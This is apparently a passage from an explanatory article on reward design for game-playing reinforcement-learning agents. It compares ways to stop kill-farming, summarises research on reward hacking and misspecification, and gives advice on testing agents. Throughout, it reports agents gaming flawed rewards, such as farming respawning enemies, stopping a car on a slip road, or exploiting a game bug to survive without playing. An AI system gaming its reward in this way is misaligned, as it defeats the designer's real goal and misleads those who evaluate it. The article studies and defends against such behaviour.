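| Original: kill pays 1, exit pays 10 | leave at once (1.34) | farm for ever (9.50) |
| Exit pays 12 | leave at once (1.61) | leave at once (9.82) |
| Kill pays 0.8 | leave at once (1.34) | leave at once (8.19) |
| Each step costs 0.01 | leave at once (0.48) | leave at once (6.37) |
| Only the first five kills pay | leave at once (1.34) | make five kills, then leave (8.70) |
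| Each enemy pays once | leave at once (1.34) | make one kill, then leave (8.31) |
| Respawning takes the payment back | leave at once (1.34) | leave at once (8.19) |

At γ = 0.99, every version, including the original, produces the same behaviour, so the designer could not use an experiment with that discount factor to work out which change was worth making.

The limit of five kills does not stop the agent from farming. At γ = 0.999, it collects all five rewards at the spawn point and then leaves, because this gives a discounted return of 8.70, compared with 8.19 for leaving at once. Waiting for each rewarded kill is still worthwhile if the reward is more than 0.86. The limit does cap the delay at 500 steps, after which the agent has a reason to leave.

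Judging by the table alone, raising the exit prize seems to work better than limiting the kills, because the agent leaves at once. The next table shows the effect of keeping these rewards and changing one other thing. γ is 0.999 unless the column lists a different value.

| Reward | γ is 0.9999 | Enemy respawns every 50 steps | Exit is 400 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit pays 12 | farms for ever | farms for ever | farms for ever |
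| Kill pays 0.8 | farms for ever | farms for ever | farms for ever |
| Each step costs 0.01 | leaves | farms for ever | leaves |
| Only the first five kills pay | leaves after five kills | leaves after five kills | leaves after five kills |
| Each enemy pays once | leaves after one kill | leaves after one kill | leaves after one kill |
| Respawning takes the payment back | leaves | leaves | leaves |

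Raising the exit prize and lowering the kill reward both fail in all three tests because they work only while the designer's numbers fit the level. The cost per step cancels the reward for a kill that takes 100 steps, whatever the discount factor, but cancels only half of it when the enemy returns twice as fast. The last three rewards work because the agent can't keep earning from the same enemy, so the designer doesn't have to know how far away the exit is or how quickly the enemy returns.

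### What the agent stops doing

Each change may also discourage fights that the designer wants. Suppose the agent has to make a detour to kill a second enemy in a side room. Under the original reward at γ = 0.999, the kill is worth a delay of up to about 115 steps. That limit drops to 97 steps if the reward for reaching the exit is 12, to 93 if the reward for a kill is 0.8, and to 59 if each step carries a penalty of 0.01.

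Under these rewards, the agent stops farming because it no longer waits 100 steps for a kill, but it also stops making 100-step detours to kill enemies elsewhere. Changing the size of the kill reward can't discourage one without the other, because both take the same time and earn the same reward. OpenAI's lowered kill weights in Dota 2 solved a different problem, which was rewarding the same kill twice.

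A penalty for each step can also teach an agent to die. At γ = 0.999, an agent that never finds the exit or kills anything loses about 10 in total, while an agent that dies at once loses almost nothing. The designer may also need to penalize dying, at least until the agent can find the exit.

If the limit is five rewarded kills, the agent may reach it at the spawn point and then have no reason to fight on the way out. Lowering the limit would shorten the delay but reward even fewer fights.

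Rewarding only the first kill of each enemy avoids this problem. The agent can still get 1 for the enemy in the side room and 1 for every new enemy on its route. It gets no reward for killing an enemy that has respawned, but it still has a reason to fight one that is dangerous or blocks the way, as the Crafter agents did with zombies. This seems the best choice when the designer wants the agent both to fight and to finish the level.

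Rewarding only the first kill of each enemy requires the program to recognise an enemy that returns. Many games create a new object with a new ID each time an enemy respawns, so a program that relies on IDs would reward every kill. It could instead give one reward per spawn point. The agent also needs a way to tell which enemies it has already been rewarded for killing. If it sees only the current screen, identical kills will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, which makes the reward harder to learn from.

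Taking back the kill reward when the enemy respawns is the most reliable way to prevent farming, but it also removes any lasting reward for optional fights. An agent trained this way may learn to run past every enemy it can avoid, which would be fine in a maze but undesirable in a shooter.

### Setting limits on behaviour

All of these changes require the designer to predict how a reward will affect behaviour. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues propose that the designer state the desired behaviour and let the training program find the penalties. The work came from the research group of the games company Ubisoft.

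The researchers first tried to find penalty sizes that worked by trial and error. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tested seven sizes of penalty for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and navigated well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

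In their method, the designer names an event and sets the largest share of steps on which it may happen. The agent then trains on

R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …,

where R is the ordinary reward and each C is 1 on steps when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The program raises the penalty λ while the event happens too often and lowers it when the agent is within the limit. The designer never has to choose λ.

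Training can fail if the agent takes a long time to satisfy a rule. Roy and colleagues tested this by giving an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. The penalty kept growing until training collapsed. They fixed this by making the weights on the rules and the main reward always add up to 1. With this change, the agent recovered once they replaced the impossible rule with a reasonable one.

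Agents trained under any one of five rules still learned to reach the goal, but agents trained under all five obeyed the rules and stopped trying to reach it. An agent that avoids fights because the penalty for dying is too large fails in the same way. Adding a sixth rule, that the agent must reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved the problem. The method also worked on a much larger map with four rules, though training took up to 50 million steps.

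These were navigation tasks, so they don't show how well the method prevents farming. A designer could limit the share of steps the agent spends at the spawn point to 5%, but the agent could still kill the enemy every time it appears by waiting just outside for 95 steps and going in for 5. The rule would also discourage an agent from defending that spot when it had a good reason to.

A rule about finishing the level is harder for the agent to get around. It would need a deadline, such as 1,000 steps, or the agent could farm until just before the time limit. If the rule requires success in 99% of episodes, the agent may farm in the remaining 1%. That may be acceptable, but the designer should know the rule allows it.

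### Why a good reward still needs testing

Rewards that never favour worse play are extremely rare, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable if some change to a policy raises its expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. They prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

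The reward with the limit of five kills is hackable, because an agent can earn more while doing worse at what the designer wants. Suppose the designer cares only about finishing the level and rewards aren't discounted. An agent that always finishes and never kills anything earns 10. An agent that makes five kills in every episode but finishes only 60% of the time earns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 on average.

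Lowering the reward for a kill doesn't remove the problem, because an agent could still earn more by making kills and finishing slightly less often. If finishing earns 10 and each kill earns 0.1, an agent that makes five kills and finishes 96% of the time earns 10.1 on average, while one that always finishes and makes no kills earns 10. Whenever the relative value of kills and finishing in the reward differs from the designer's, some change in behaviour will increase the agent's reward but produce a result the designer considers worse.

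But under the capped reward, the best policy is still to make five kills and finish every time, which earns 15. Training could produce the agent that finishes 60% of the time and then go on to reach this policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is a complicated behaviour that no training program is likely to discover.

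If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The shaped reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as the designer's original reward, which is useful only if the original reward was sound.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, then unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist. A neural network that assigns probabilities to its actions isn't limited to a finite set. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the possible policies or limiting how far training optimises the reward, and checking the trained agent before anyone relies on it.

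### Measuring the outcome apart from the reward

Many designers revise a reward by training an agent, looking at the result and changing the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid game.

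In this game, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it may become thirsty again at any step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The participants chose one reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers checked whether the best policy under each submitted reward was also the best policy for the actual aim. 83% of the rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, to encourage it to drink before eating. The agent's best plan was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting the 0.3 repeatedly. Another participant's reward worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners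 but had the same fault when they were in opposite ones.

Most participants chose their rewards by ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. The same habit can produce a kill reward that agents can farm. A dead enemy is better than a live one, so a designer gives a point for each kill without considering how many points the agent could collect.

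A reward can also suit one training method and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards at three discount factors. The rewards that worked best at one discount factor were barely more likely than others to work well at another. With one reward, agents averaged roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. These figures reflect how quickly agents learned as well as which policy was best, and they all come from one small game. Still, they suggest that designers should retest a reward after changing the discount factor or the training method.

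One recommendation is to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn it. In a level where the agent must reach an exit, the first definition might be the share of episodes in which it does so within 1,000 steps. If the designer also wants fights, this definition should include the share of different enemies killed on the way. The program should record these figures but never use them to reward the agent, because the designer would then have no independent way to notice farming.

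### Testing before and after training

A designer can easily find some mistakes before training by writing two short scripts, one that farms and one that goes straight to the exit, and running both through the actual reward program. If the farming script has the higher return at the planned discount factor or at a higher one, the reward needs more work. Running scripts this way also tests the code. A third script that makes one kill and then leaves would reveal the missing deduction in the earlier example, because its return at γ = 0.9999 would be 10.7, compared with 9.8 for leaving at once.

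After training, the designer can change the level to see what the agent's behaviour depends on. Under the original reward at γ = 0.999, farming is worth more than leaving only when the enemy returns within about 115 steps. Agents trained with respawn intervals of 50 and 100 steps should therefore farm, and an agent trained with an interval of 200 steps should leave. If the agent trained at 200 steps also stays at the spawn point, the reward is probably not the reason, and the agent may never have found the exit.

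A designer can test what an agent has learned by changing the level only for the test, as in the Kangaroo experiment without monkeys. Training a new agent on the changed level instead shows what the reward encourages.

Designers can remove one part of the reward and train the agent again to measure what the change improves and what it makes worse, as in the test of the healing reward in Pokémon Red.

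The designer can test more directly whether the reward or poor exploration is at fault by taking an agent that already finishes the level, perhaps one that learned from recordings of people, and continuing to train it on the reward. If it stops finishing and begins to farm, the reward favours farming. This happened by accident with the StarCraft II team that learned to win and then kept its enemies alive. If the agent continues to finish, the original agent probably never found the exit, but this is weaker evidence because this one may not have discovered how to farm yet.

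### Testing stronger agents

A reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic control, a simulated epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game River Raid. They trained networks of many sizes for each, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks did worse at the true objective with five of the nine rewards, and in four of these cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

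In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the other cars didn't have to slow down. A designer who had tested only small networks would not have seen this problem.

In a River Raid experiment that the researchers called a "pacifist run", the agent gained reward for staying alive and lost reward for shooting, while the true objective was the game's score. A designer might add a similar penalty for shooting to stop an agent from farming kills. Larger networks generally steered better, shot less and survived longer, and they scored more because the plane earned points for passing checkpoints. The penalty therefore did no harm on average, but only because the game also rewards progress.

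Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. These agents earned a high reward by surviving without shooting, but they weren't playing the game. The average results for each network size didn't show the exploit.

Longer training did cause trouble with the other River Raid reward. The true objective was to stay alive while moving smoothly, but the flawed reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. At first, the returns on both rose. With more training, the return on the flawed reward kept rising while performance on the true objective fell. A designer who stopped training early would have concluded that the reward was sound.

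A positive correlation between the reward and the true objective doesn't rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including some where the agent exploited the reward, and it was lower after training than near the start. A designer should therefore continue some training runs well past the planned stopping point, with a larger network if possible, and plot the true objective alongside the reward. If the true objective falls, an earlier saved version of the agent may be the best one to use.

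Stronger agents don't always do worse, as River Raid and the fake crafting table in Minecraft show, so a designer has to test them.

### Automatic warnings and replays

In some games, the true objective is hard to measure, so researchers have looked for ways to detect reward hacking without measuring it. Pan and colleagues compared each new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that people had already checked, and treated a large difference as a possible sign of reward hacking. They tested this method on the traffic and epidemic simulations, but not on River Raid.

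The detectors gave a problematic agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, where random scoring would do so half the time. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Detection is difficult partly because a better agent also acts differently from the trusted one. A detector of this kind might have flagged a Q*bert agent that learned to kill Coily with the disc as readily as one that jumped off the pyramid with him.

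The automatic warning in the MiniGrid experiments could also wrongly flag agents that were still learning, so a warning is a good reason to watch an agent but not to reject it.

Designers still need to watch replays because people can notice exploits that nobody thought to measure. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 had not been documented before, so a designer who searches the literature for exploits in a particular game is likely to miss some.

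A designer who watches only a few random episodes can easily miss an exploit. If an agent uses an exploit in 1% of its episodes, a person who watches 30 of them has a 74% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 episodes. A program can select the episodes with the highest reward, the ones with high reward in which the agent didn't finish, and the ones with the most kills in one small area. The designer should watch those first, then some ordinary episodes to check that the agent still fights when it should.
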